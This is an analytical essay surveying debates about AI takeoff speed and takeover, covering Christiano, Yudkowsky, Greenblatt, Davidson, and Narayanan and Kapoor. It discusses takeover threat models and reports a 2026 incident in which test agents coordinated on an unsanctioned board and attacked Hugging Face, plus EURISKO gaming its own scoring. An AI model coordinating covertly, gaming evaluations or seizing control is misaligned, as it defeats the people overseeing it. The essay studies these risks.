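Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an indifferent AI would kill people by using sunlight and living matter for its own purposes. It would also have a reason to remove them, because people who had built one superintelligence could build a rival. Christiano replied that the AI would gain so little by killing people that even a tiny preference for human survival could outweigh it. He guessed that keeping the Earth livable would delay the AI's expansion by roughly a month, and that killing everyone would increase the resources it could eventually obtain by between a trillionth and a billionth.

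Christiano nevertheless put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 percent. He thought the most likely cause of humanity's death would be conflict between AI systems, since one that paused for even a few days might lose to its rivals. If he is right, the single dominant AI that Yudkowsky expects would have less reason to wreck the planet than several competing ones.

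Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, makes a similar argument in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He estimates that a takeover by misaligned AI would on average kill about half of all people, with a 25 percent chance of killing everyone. He attributes the largest part of that risk to industrial expansion, which he gives a 15 percent chance of causing extinction. One commenter objected that a billionth of the reachable universe could still be an entire galaxy, and compared the AI to a shopper who likes apples a little and peaches a lot, and so spends the whole budget on peaches. Greenblatt answered that he meant an AI willing to give up a small share of its resources to keep people alive, just as few humans would kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy.

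Soares thinks that getting an AI to care even slightly about people would be almost as hard as giving it the right goals. The disagreement is about the motives of a kind of mind that doesn't exist yet, so the percentages are little more than guesses. Greenblatt calls his own notes "low-effort". But Christiano points out a gap in the case for certain extinction, because an AI that could use the Earth's resources might still be willing to give up a billionth of what it could have.

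An uninhabitable Earth and human extinction are also different outcomes. Greenblatt notes that an AI could boil the oceans and still keep some people alive in a shelter. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a disaster could destroy modern civilisation without killing everyone, because people live in many places and some depend much less than others on modern infrastructure. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why none of the survivors could adapt.

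### Disaster without a jump, and a jump without disaster

Karnofsky's argument requires only human-level AI in very large numbers, so a gradual rise in capability could also produce an AI population able to defeat humanity. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes how AI could lead to "omnicide", the killing of all or almost all humans, even if nobody means to kill anyone. It classifies the possibilities by who intends the killing: states, other institutions, individuals, AI itself or nobody.

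In their unintended case, robots become common assistants and then win legal rights. They join the workforce, and soon most of the economy consists of machines producing for other machines. Covering farmland with solar panels and other infrastructure becomes more profitable than growing food. People protest, but they have little money and few votes, and within a few years most of them starve. This happens without a sudden leap in intelligence, and much of it looks like ordinary economic growth. The least likely part seems to be that governments would keep giving up land and political power as their own citizens go hungry.

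Their example of killing by states also doesn't require a sudden jump in capability. In it, countries hand their defences over to AI, with fixed rules about when to retaliate. One border violation triggers an automatic response, which triggers another, and leaders who try to reverse the process look weak at home. The war escalates quickly, but the technology behind it has developed over years.

Sienicki and Sienicki add an outcome in which nobody has to die. People could hand over so many decisions to AI that they permanently lose any real influence over their future, while remaining numerous and prosperous.

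A sudden jump could also end without a catastrophe. The AI might have the goals its developers intended, or it might surpass every human scientist but control no money, machinery or networks. It might have no use for more industry, or it might build that industry away from the Earth.

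## The case for a rise that is fast but continuous

Christiano set out the main argument for continuous progress in a 2018 essay, "Takeoff speeds". His main disagreement with Yudkowsky is about how much the world will change before anyone builds a superintelligence. Christiano expects weaker AI to have changed it radically by then, while Yudkowsky thinks life could look fairly ordinary until very shortly beforehand.

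### Why weaker versions should come first

Christiano claims that a worse version of a machine is easier to build than a good one, and that a worse version of a very powerful AI would still have a very large effect. As an invented example, suppose a finished system could do the work of a thousand engineers, and an earlier version, slower and less reliable, could do the work of three hundred. Some company would sell the earlier version rather than wait. When the finished system arrived, it would improve on one that already did the work of three hundred engineers.

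The case for continuous progress depends on competition. A large gap between one system and the next means that everyone missed a valuable improvement for some time, which is more likely when few people are looking for one. AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, played the board game Go far better than earlier programs. Christiano thought this gap arose because too few people had been interested in the problem to build the intermediate programs. He expected many fewer such leaps if investors put hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars into AI.

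Christiano saw no good reason to believe that weaker AI would be nearly useless because it lacked a single essential ingredient. If AI became powerful only after crossing a threshold of generality, he expected it to cross that threshold long before it could transform the world. If someone could get a sudden gain by training a much larger model, someone else would probably have trained a medium-sized one already.

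Christiano called nuclear weapons the biggest exception to his rule, because armies had no bomb a tenth as good to use while physicists worked on the real one. There were strong reasons to expect a jump in that case, though. He said that equally strong reasons would more or less persuade him to expect one in AI, but he hadn't found any.

### The test in growth rates

Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output completes a four-year doubling (growth of about 19 percent a year) before its first one-year doubling (100 percent). He also expected an eight-year doubling (9 percent a year) before a two-year doubling (41 percent). He thought that "merely very powerful" AI might raise growth from today's 3 percent or so to something like 50 percent, and that going from there to 100 percent would probably take years.

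The table shows three invented paths for the world economy, each starting from an output of 100. Each cell gives the year's growth, with year-end output in brackets.

| Year | Gradual acceleration | Steep acceleration | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% (106) | 3% (103) | 3% (103) |
| 2 | 12% (119) | 3% (106) | 3% (106) |
| 3 | 25% (148) | 15% (122) | 3% (109) |
| 4 | 50% (223) | 75% (214) | 3% (113) |
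| 5 | 100% (445) | 375% (1,014) | 100% (225) |

On the first two paths, output more than doubles in the first four years, so both count as slow takeoffs. The jump fails the test because output has risen by only 13 percent when the one-year doubling begins.

Steep acceleration can pass the test even if growth is normal until the end of year two and output almost quintuples in year five. People would see one year of unusual growth, at 15 percent in year three, before the economy grew by 75 percent in year four. The test rules out a sudden jump from an ordinary economy, but it allows changes that few governments could keep up with.

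Economic output may also be the wrong measure of takeoff speed, as *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* argues. One reader of that essay suggested watching the share prices of companies such as Google, since investors might anticipate profits from AI well before those profits appeared in economic statistics.

### What Christiano and Yudkowsky predicted

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about this in late 2021, partly in a long exchange on the chat service Discord. According to the blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, which summarises the dispute, Yudkowsky doubted that a four-year doubling would come first, because regulation or concealment by the AI could keep economic growth normal while the AI's real ability rose. He seriously suggested that AI might destroy the world before the average person could buy a self-driving car.

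They also disagreed about what a smooth trend proves. One commenter, Matthew Barnett, pointed out that the GPT language models had mostly continued an existing trend on Penn Treebank, a test of how well a model predicts text. Another, Gwern, replied that nobody could have predicted the models' new abilities from those scores. The blog post illustrates the problem with an AI whose IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 results in a paper in a minor journal, but going from 66 to 200 at the same rate transforms society.

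Christiano answered that Yudkowsky could choose a measure he considered more important, such as the number of jobs AI does or the money people pay for it, and that Christiano would predict gradual change in that too. He was sceptical of a theory that offered no measure at all. This is fair, because a forecast of a jump in something nobody can measure is very hard to test. But Yudkowsky is still right that nobody can tell from a smooth curve which point on it is dangerous.

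Even the evolution of humans from apes, Yudkowsky's favourite example of a jump, took about seven million years. That is 1.4 percent of the 500 million years since the Cambrian period, when most major groups of animals appeared. The same share of AI's history, which began in 1955, is about one year. The comparison is very forced, as the blog post says, but it shows how a process with many intermediate stages could still be over quickly.

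Christiano argued that AI would be mediocre at improving itself before it was great at it, but this also left the timing open. Yudkowsky replied that "before" might mean a month, or even an hour. The blog post mostly agrees with Christiano. It suggests that the process had already begun with Codex, an early AI coding tool that probably made AI research slightly easier but didn't bring superintelligence within days. It also argues that AI could do much of the research before it can do all of it, just as interns in some laboratories do a large part of the work and a brilliant professor solves the few problems they can't.

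Gradual automation could still produce a very steep rise. If the work left to people were the only limit on progress, AI that did half of the research would double the pace. Doing 90 percent would make research ten times faster, and doing 99 percent would make it a hundred times faster. In practice, experiments also need computing power and time, so the real gains would be smaller. But most of the acceleration could come from automating the last few percent of the work, without any single breakthrough.

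The two men had trouble finding a prediction that would separate their views, because both expected steady growth until the moment when Yudkowsky thought everyone would suddenly die. They eventually bet on how soon AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Yudkowsky thought an early win slightly more likely than Christiano did. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores at the July 2025 contest. An early success counts a little in Yudkowsky's favour, but it is much better evidence of how fast AI was improving than of whether it would jump.

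The debate seems to have moved some of its audience towards Yudkowsky. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, the estimated chance that Christiano's test would be met fell by about 4 percent afterwards, to 69 percent. In a small survey with a scale from 1 (strongly Christiano) to 9 (strongly Yudkowsky), the median answer rose from 5 to 7. Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

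### Davidson's model

Davidson tried to calculate how long a continuous takeoff would last. His 2023 model is based on effective compute, the amount of computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. In the model, more effective compute lets AI do a larger share of the world's work. This attracts more investment, and AI begins to help design chips and algorithms, so effective compute grows even faster.

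The model's estimate of about three years to go from 20 percent of jobs to all of them depends heavily on how much more effective compute the harder jobs need. Suppose they need 10,000 times as much, again an invented number. If effective compute grew fivefold every year, reaching that level would take almost six years. To reach it in three, effective compute would have to grow more than twentyfold a year, and the feedback from AI and investment would have to supply the extra growth.

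Davidson made his estimate when there was little direct evidence of how much AI speeds up AI research. His model is now more useful for explaining how a takeoff could speed up without a jump than for forecasting how long it would take.

### Continuity as a working assumption

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's plan for making advanced AI safe, assumes a form of continuity in which general capability does not leap far ahead while inputs such as computing power and research effort grow fairly gradually. The plan depends on this assumption because developers who went in one step from today's chatbots to AI that could replace all human workers would almost certainly fail to foresee some serious problem. If capability rises in smaller steps, they can test their safety methods on each new system and find mistaken assumptions before building the next.

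The assumption concerns general capability, so a particular skill, such as breaking into computers, could still appear abruptly once a threshold is crossed. The assumption also doesn't limit how quickly capability rises. If AI did the research, research effort could grow very quickly, and a rise that was perfectly smooth in relation to that effort might take only a few months.

Suppose a company's models reach a new level of ability every six months, and the company tests its safety methods at each level. If research then becomes 18 times faster, the models reach a new level about every ten days. The steps are no larger than before, but the testers have about ten days to understand the results, fix any faults and check the fixes.

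### Why this view is not reassuring

A continuous rise should give people some chance to study AI slightly weaker than themselves and persuade governments to act. It also makes the situation harder for any one group to control, because many companies and governments would be competing, and a plan could be out of date before anyone carried it out. After a sudden jump, whoever built the first superintelligence might decide what happened next.

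Raemon, a writer quoted at the end of the blog post on the debate, found Christiano's future potentially more frightening than Yudkowsky's, because fairly unremarkable AI systems might get out of control and kill everyone before a superintelligence existed. Even if people prevented that, they would still have to deal with superintelligence later.

Christiano's forecasts became much more alarming in 2026. In September he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees OpenAI. At the time, Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) described him as someone who had long believed in a relatively gradual takeoff and now feared an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

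In *personal statement on joining the openai nonprofit board* (Christiano, 2026), Christiano thought the full automation of AI research could easily be anywhere from several months to several years away. Once it happened, the feedback might be strong enough to overcome shortages of computing power and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Six months could then bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. He also worried that developers' practice of training AI to obtain as much reward as it can might lead it to seek power and hide what it had done.

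In November he gave a long podcast interview and three public talks in Toronto, the Hinton Lectures. Christiano and Wiblin published the text of the lectures, in which he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By a takeover he meant that AI systems would control what happens on Earth as people do today, and a person trying to stop them would have as little chance as a private citizen fighting the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, either during the takeover or soon afterwards if humanity couldn't keep its environment habitable.

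His estimates refer to different events and depend on different conditions:

| When | Event | Condition | His estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | Catastrophe within one year | All things considered | 4% |
| September | Catastrophe within three years | All things considered | 15% |
| November | AI takeover, no exact date given | Developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can | About 50% |
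| November | AI takeover within one year | All things considered | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| November | Superintelligence within one year | Developers do not slow down | About one in three |

The one-year takeover figure comes from the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). Christiano added there that the risk would be significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. He was speaking as a private citizen, not for OpenAI's board. In the lectures he said that neither a quantitative model nor a set of comparable past events could supply a probability, so every figure is a personal judgement. The increase since September is large, but "nearer 10% than 1%" is too rough to support a precise calculation.

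He changed his mind largely because of mathematical results. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he pointed to hundreds that AI systems from OpenAI and its rival Anthropic had produced in about a month. He also cited evidence that progress at Anthropic had sped up. That evidence came from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, and a later section examines it. *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that the forecaster Eli Lifland responded to the same evidence by moving his median date for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. Its writer thought the companies' earlier statements should already have persuaded people.

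BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that Christiano used his second lecture to ask what would happen if AI research went the same way as mathematics. He argued that AI had produced more mathematical advances in October than were made in the previous decade. He admitted that AI research is "messier" than mathematics and depends more on computing power, but it also attracts far more money and attention.

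The comparison gives a reason to take a sudden acceleration seriously, but it is weak evidence of how large it would be. A computer can check many proofs in minutes, but testing a new way of training large models may require training one, which can take weeks and thousands of chips.

Christiano also doubted that companies could slow down safely. According to Constantin, he wanted them to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect their work from theft, which he thought would take at least months and possibly a year. Otherwise, a company that paused because its AI looked dangerous might lose the technology to a rival that carried on. Christiano acknowledged that few people shared this view, but if he is right, the extra time from a continuous rise could help very little.

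### Continuous progress and hard takeoff

Christiano's 2026 forecasts fit awkwardly with his 2018 test. If world output has grown by about 3 percent a year for the last three years, it would have to grow by about 83 percent in the coming year to complete a four-year doubling. Nobody would expect that from an economy still growing normally, yet he thinks there is about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within that year if developers don't slow down.

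The test could still be met if the economy took years to respond to superintelligence. A four-year doubling might then come before a one-year doubling, as he predicted, but people could have lost control before either. The order of the doublings would then be little evidence of whether anyone had time to act.

Christiano's September scenario is also effectively a hard takeoff, although it does not require a jump. In it, nine years of progress happen in six months, which is 18 times the average pace of those nine years, and he believed this would result in superintelligence.

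The economist Noah Smith goes further and doubts that it matters much whether an intelligence explosion happens. In about three years, AI went from struggling to add four-digit numbers to solving problems that no mathematician had solved, and nobody calls that an explosion. At the present rate, AI would become superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years anyway. Smith also doubts that smooth progress in AI would produce smooth economic growth. Firms often ignore a technology until it is useful enough to adopt, then make most of their gains quickly, as factories did with electricity.

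Smith is sceptical of plans to slow AI down for the same reason. If there is a level of ability at which an explosion begins, AI that improves at half the speed will still reach it, perhaps in 2037 instead of 2032. He thinks a slowdown might help if progress stays steady, because safety research could catch up. But he thinks only a complete halt would prevent an explosion, and he doesn't believe anyone could achieve a complete halt.

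This argument is convincing about where AI is heading but less convincing about the value of extra time. Five more years would not remove the threshold, but researchers could use them to test whether their safety methods work on AI just below it.

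## The case that AI will spread like earlier technologies

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about how AI's capability will rise. Narayanan and Kapoor, the two computer scientists who expect AI to spread over decades, think the time people take to put it to use matters more. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), so the word doesn't mean minor. They use it to mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control and that it will change society at about the pace of earlier inventions. They present this as the median outcome but don't give it a probability.

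Interest in the essay rose after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that anyone who adopted their view for that reason had probably misunderstood it. Their forecast never depended on progress stalling, so a new breakthrough shouldn't count against it.

### Four stages

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from the laboratory to the economy into four stages, and diffusion covers the last two. The table gives examples from software development. The measures and most of the limits come from *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference.

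| Stage | Example | Usual measure | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Better language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Products | Agents that write and run code | Studies of how much users gain | Unreliable output |
| Early adoption | Individuals build simple apps | Surveys | People need time to learn to use the tools well and safely |
| Adaptation | Firms make software for each team | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and customs have to change |

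The later stages also limit the earlier ones. Narayanan thinks AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing, which requires people to use it. Self-driving cars show how slow this can be. Their makers have to drive them on real streets to discover many of the unusual situations in which the cars fail, but can't safely put many cars on the streets until they have dealt with those situations. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, traces the development of Waymo's cars back 20 years.

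Narayanan's research team has tried to measure the limit on products. Suppose an agent completes 70 percent of its tasks correctly. If it always succeeds at the same kinds of task, a company can give it those and leave the rest to people. If its failures are unpredictable, somebody has to check all of its work. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), he said that none of the agent benchmarks his team had examined distinguished these two cases.

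The team therefore measured consistency separately, along with whether agents cope with small changes, recognise their own failures and avoid irreversible damage. Across models that three leading companies had released over about two years, accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

### Electric factories

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of slow adaptation is the electrification of factories. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Electric motors appeared in the 1880s, but factories didn't make large gains from them until the 1920s, according to a wiki entry also called *AI as Normal Technology*.

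At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. Engineers called this "group drive", according to a blog post on AI adoption by the software company Cutover. The large gains came from "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor. Owners could then build single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work. They also had to train and hire workers differently, and labour laws changed. Narayanan says it took 40 years to develop this way of working. Cutover reports that electricity did not supply 75 percent of manufacturing power until 1929, nearly half a century after Edison opened his first power station.

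A firm that gives every employee a chatbot but keeps its old departments and approval procedures is much like a factory with group drive. The comparison is less useful for predicting how long the change will take. Part of the delay in electrification came from building power stations and replacing factories that still worked. AI needs new data centres, but a firm with an internet connection can start using a model on the day of its release. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant access has removed one source of delay, but they think it has sped up diffusion only slightly.

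Electrification also supports Noah Smith's point that economic gains can come abruptly. After decades of modest effects, its large gains came within about ten years.

### How far AI has spread

In US Census Bureau surveys, about 18 percent of firms said they used AI in November 2025 and 22 percent in July 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). At that pace, half of firms would be using AI by early 2031. Large companies are moving faster. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey published in August, found that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27 percent a year earlier. But the share reporting any effect on operating profit was unchanged at 37 percent.

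A firm or person can count as a user while using AI very little. Narayanan's slides show that about 40 percent of US adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. He put the gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that each hour of use added about as much output as 15 extra minutes of work.

Narayanan also points to OpenAI's "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering. According to the technology publisher O'Reilly, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's free users and 7 percent of its paying users used these models on a given day. GPT-5 then began choosing automatically when to think, and use rose sharply. The example supports the case for slow adoption but also weakens it, because a change to the product quickly removed much of the delay.

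Users and revenue have grown far faster than one would expect from these figures. A popular chart shows ChatGPT reaching its first 100 million users much faster than earlier services did. Narayanan and Kapoor call it misleading because some of those services were useful only once a person's friends had joined, and Spotify initially required an invitation. The chart also stops after two months, and they say ChatGPT apparently took another year to reach 200 million. Still, few products with 100 million users double that number in a year.

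Revenue is harder to dismiss, since people rarely keep paying for something they don't use. OpenAI's annualised revenue, which projects its current rate of sales over a full year, rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News's *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, reports a further rise by September 2026.

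World output is well over $100 trillion a year, so even $70 billion in revenue is less than 0.1 percent of it. If that revenue tripled every year for four years, it would reach about 5 percent. No company has ever come close to that, and growth will probably slow. But AI's small share of the economy today is weak evidence that diffusion will take decades.

Software development is a good test because programmers adopt new tools early and face few regulations. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, divide the work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that somebody has tested and will answer for. They cite *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, in which AI agents led to an eightfold increase in lines of code but only a 30 percent increase in releases.

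Simple arithmetic gives a similar result. Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging were about a third of the work to begin with. Suppose a project used to take 24 hours, eight of them spent on coding. If coding becomes eight times faster and nothing else changes, the project takes 17 hours, so developers can finish about 41 percent more projects. Even if coding took no time at all, they could finish only 50 percent more.

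The match is approximate, because lines of code are a poor measure of speed and releases vary in size. The calculation also assumes that AI will not take over much of the other two-thirds. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move on to harder decisions as AI takes over the easier ones, and they expect companies to keep someone accountable for what they release. But competition could push companies to supervise AI less. Narayanan and Kapoor regard the reported cases of unsupervised agents deleting databases as rare exceptions, but they call the lack of data on poorly supervised use one of the most critical gaps.

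The effect on jobs has also been modest so far. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Federal Reserve economists who found that employment of US software engineers is still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would without AI. In a survey they also cite, 21 percent of executives had made large job cuts in anticipation of AI, while only 2 percent had made them because of AI they had put to use.

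### A laboratory needs no customers

The main reply is that diffusion limits AI's effect on the economy, but a takeoff could happen inside one company. *Lab vs. Life* notes that in *AI 2027*, the scenario of competing AIs mentioned earlier, superintelligence emerges in relative isolation in a research laboratory. Developers can use a new model for their own research before releasing it, so slow adoption elsewhere would not necessarily delay them.

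In a related objection, *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI a normal technology. The accelerating curve in the earlier table also looked gradual at first.

AI researchers have predicted a long gap between capability and use. Sarma and colleagues report a 2023 survey whose median forecast was that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but that full automation of labour would not come until 2116. The wording of the questions strongly affected the answers, so the exact dates mean little. But even a 69-year gap would not rule out a takeoff in 2047, because it could happen long before most employers had changed anything.

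### Sixty years without an explosion

Another response, from El Louadi's *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025), is that the sixty years since Good's article have brought no evidence of an intelligence explosion. He says every experiment designed to test the idea produced small gains over one or two cycles and then levelled off. Human researchers conceived all the major new designs of 2023 to 2025, and even when AI systems trained against themselves, people chose the goals and the rules. He also argues that AI doing its own research should make each advance cheaper, whereas companies have been spending more and more.

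Good's argument has been tested for far less than sixty years, because it applies only to machines that can do AI research, and for nearly all of that time no machine could.

Two of El Louadi's graphs are also much weaker evidence than he suggests. The first shows smooth progress from 2012 to 2025, but he calculated this progress instead of measuring it. He applied a standard formula to the growth in computing power used for training to work out how far models' errors should have fallen. The line would be smooth even if real models had suddenly started improving faster. Epoch AI, the research organisation that supplied his data on computing power, found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its capability index rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before.

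The second graph shows yearly gains on MMLU, the set of exam questions described earlier, falling from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending on research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. El Louadi takes this as a sign of diminishing returns, but scores were already close to the maximum. Going from 44 to 60.1 percent eliminates 29 percent of a model's wrong answers, and going from 86 to 89.6 percent eliminates 26 percent. By that measure, progress hardly slowed. Returns to research may well be diminishing, as a later section discusses, but this graph isn't enough to establish that.

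Events since November 2025 cast the most doubt on El Louadi's claim that people direct research at every stage. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, and people still supervised the work.

Narayanan's team has tested AI agents on research problems that human researchers had solved but not yet made public, and those researchers judged the agents' work. In *At a glance*, a list of their essays, Narayanan and Kapoor summarise the early results from two case studies with the title "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research". El Louadi's narrower claim, that no AI has sustained its own improvement without people, therefore still stands.

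El Louadi also says that no AI has shown strategic awareness of its own, and that current failures are ordinary engineering problems. This became harder to defend in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test was scored, not to gain power over the world, but they did coordinate for a purpose that nobody had given them.

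### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor's answer still applies if self-improvement begins in a laboratory. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they say they think the word "intelligence" is used for two different things: capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is the ability to change the world. People today have much the same brains as people in ancient times but far more power, because they have better tools and more knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so better AI should also make its users more powerful.

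On this view, many limits on an AI are external, and it can't remove them by redesigning itself. Medical approval is one, because clinical trials often need thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years.

In his keynote, Narayanan also denied that recursive self-improvement would automatically lead to superintelligence. The term could describe a model that tries many small changes to its design and keeps those that work, much as existing tools do, or one that replaces the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers. He expects AI to improve fastest at work that a computer can check, such as making models run more efficiently, and doubts that it will soon match human creativity, which nobody knows how to score. The mathematical results that impressed Christiano later in 2026 do not clearly refute him, since a computer can check many of them.

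Narayanan and Kapoor believe that more capability would bring little advantage in some tasks. No one, however intelligent, could forecast the weather precisely a year ahead, because small errors grow too quickly. More controversially, they predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion already looks doubtful. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI beat debate champions at persuasion and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. Giving to charity isn't necessarily against a person's interests, so this finding doesn't directly refute the prediction.

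The distinction between capability and power is useful, but an AI might gain power that nobody gave it, through the deception and hacking that Karnofsky and Bostrom describe. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not have to wait for firms to reorganise. Whether an AI could keep such power depends on how well people can contain it. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI without first giving it the right goals, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

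They acknowledge that this claim about safety rests on largely different arguments from their forecast of slow economic change, and that a reader can accept one without the other. The history of electrification supports only the forecast. In a footnote to their guide, they also concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

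## Whether ordinary software offers any precedent

AI is more closely related to ordinary software than to electricity, which Narayanan and Kapoor compare it with. People have been writing programs for about eighty years, and although some have failed badly, none has suddenly become superhuman and devastated the planet. The no-precedent claim is that nothing in this history resembles a hard takeoff that leaves the Earth uninhabitable.

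### Who makes the claim, and what they infer

No prominent author seems to have made the full claim, though several people have made parts of it. On the sceptical side, El Louadi argues that no evidence of an intelligence explosion has appeared in sixty years, and Vinge counted the failure of large software projects among the signs that the Singularity was not coming.

People who expect great disruption argue for other parts of the hard-takeoff claim. Patrick McKenzie, who has worked in software for his whole career, said in Complex Systems' *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely* that the next couple of years would be "discontinuously weird with our previous experience". But he said his worry about near-term human extinction was only slightly more than zero. Soares, who does expect extinction, said in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us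 all?* (2025) that AI "is not traditional software". He was explaining why developers find a model's behaviour hard to correct, and was not addressing whether any program has ever jumped suddenly in capability.

Sceptics argue that because no program has ever jumped suddenly in capability, the next one probably won't either. People who worry about a hard takeoff argue that the lack of a precedent means experience with software is no guide. Developers usually fix faults after users complain, which would be useless against a fault that killed everyone.

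The sceptics' argument works only if AI is similar enough to other software for that software's safe record to count as evidence, while the argument for worry works only if AI differs in some way that matters. Someone who thinks AI is too unusual to be repaired the way other software is can't be reassured by that record, but also can't treat the lack of precedent as evidence that a takeoff is coming.

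A catastrophic hard takeoff would combine a jump in capability, self-amplification (each improvement makes the next one faster or easier to find) and irreversible harm across the world. Programs have produced limited versions of some of these separately.

### Programs that improve programs

A compiler is a program that translates the code people write into instructions a processor can run. Many compilers are self-hosting, which means they are written in the language they translate, so they can translate their own code. Timothy Hart and Michael Levin wrote an early self-hosting compiler for Lisp at MIT in 1962. A better self-hosting compiler can produce a better version of itself, which sounds like the start of Good's loop.

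Suppose a compiler takes 100 seconds to translate its own code. A programmer then adds a technique that cuts the running time of every program it translates by 20 percent. When the compiler translates itself, it produces one that does the same job in 80 seconds. When that faster compiler translates itself, it produces an exact copy, because it applies the same techniques. The standard procedure for building GCC, a widely used free compiler, relies on this. It builds the compiler three times in a row and checks that the second and third versions match, since a difference would indicate a bug. The gain ends after one round because a faster compiler is no better at finding new techniques.

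From the 1960s, the engineer Douglas Engelbart and his group at the Stanford Research Institute built tools for their own work and used them to build better tools, a strategy he called bootstrapping. At a demonstration in San Francisco in December 1968, he presented the mouse, linked documents and a way for two people in different places to edit the same text. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about Engelbart in 2008, because if tools for making tools were enough to cause a takeoff, his group should have advanced much faster than everyone else. The group was years ahead in some respects, but in the 1970s it lost many of its staff, several of them to Xerox's research centre, and then its funding. Yudkowsky's explanation was that the process wasn't recursive enough, because the tools made it easier to write and share ideas but didn't improve the brains that produced them.

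EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat developed at Stanford around 1980, came closer to improving its own methods. It worked with heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as looking at extreme cases, and some heuristics could modify others or create new ones. Lenat used it to design a fleet for a space-combat game, and in 1981 he won the American championship with a swarm of slow, heavily armed ships. The organisers changed the rules, but he won again in 1982. Lenat gave himself 60 percent of the credit for the first win and EURISKO 40 percent, because he had regularly gone through its results and thrown out the bad ones.

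Self-modification also produced odd results. EURISKO scored its heuristics by how useful their discoveries were, and one heuristic earned a high score by listing itself as a co-discoverer of what other heuristics had found. Progress slowed once the program had used up the easy variations. Lenat concluded that it needed far more knowledge of the world, and in 1984 he began Cyc, a project in which people entered that knowledge by hand.

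The fastest case is AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in December 2017. It started with the rules of chess and no examples of human play. It played against itself, adjusted its neural network to favour the moves that led to wins, and then played again as a slightly stronger opponent. After about four hours of training, it outperformed Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. In a later 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155 and lost six.

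AlphaZero did amplify itself, because better play produced better training games. But part of its speed came from the 5,000 specialised chips DeepMind used to generate the games. A single chip would have needed more than two years to do what they did in four hours. AlphaZero's progress also levelled off. Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the program could test millions of games without interacting with the outside world. Getting better at chess did not make it better at designing learning programs, and it still used the learning method that DeepMind's researchers had written.

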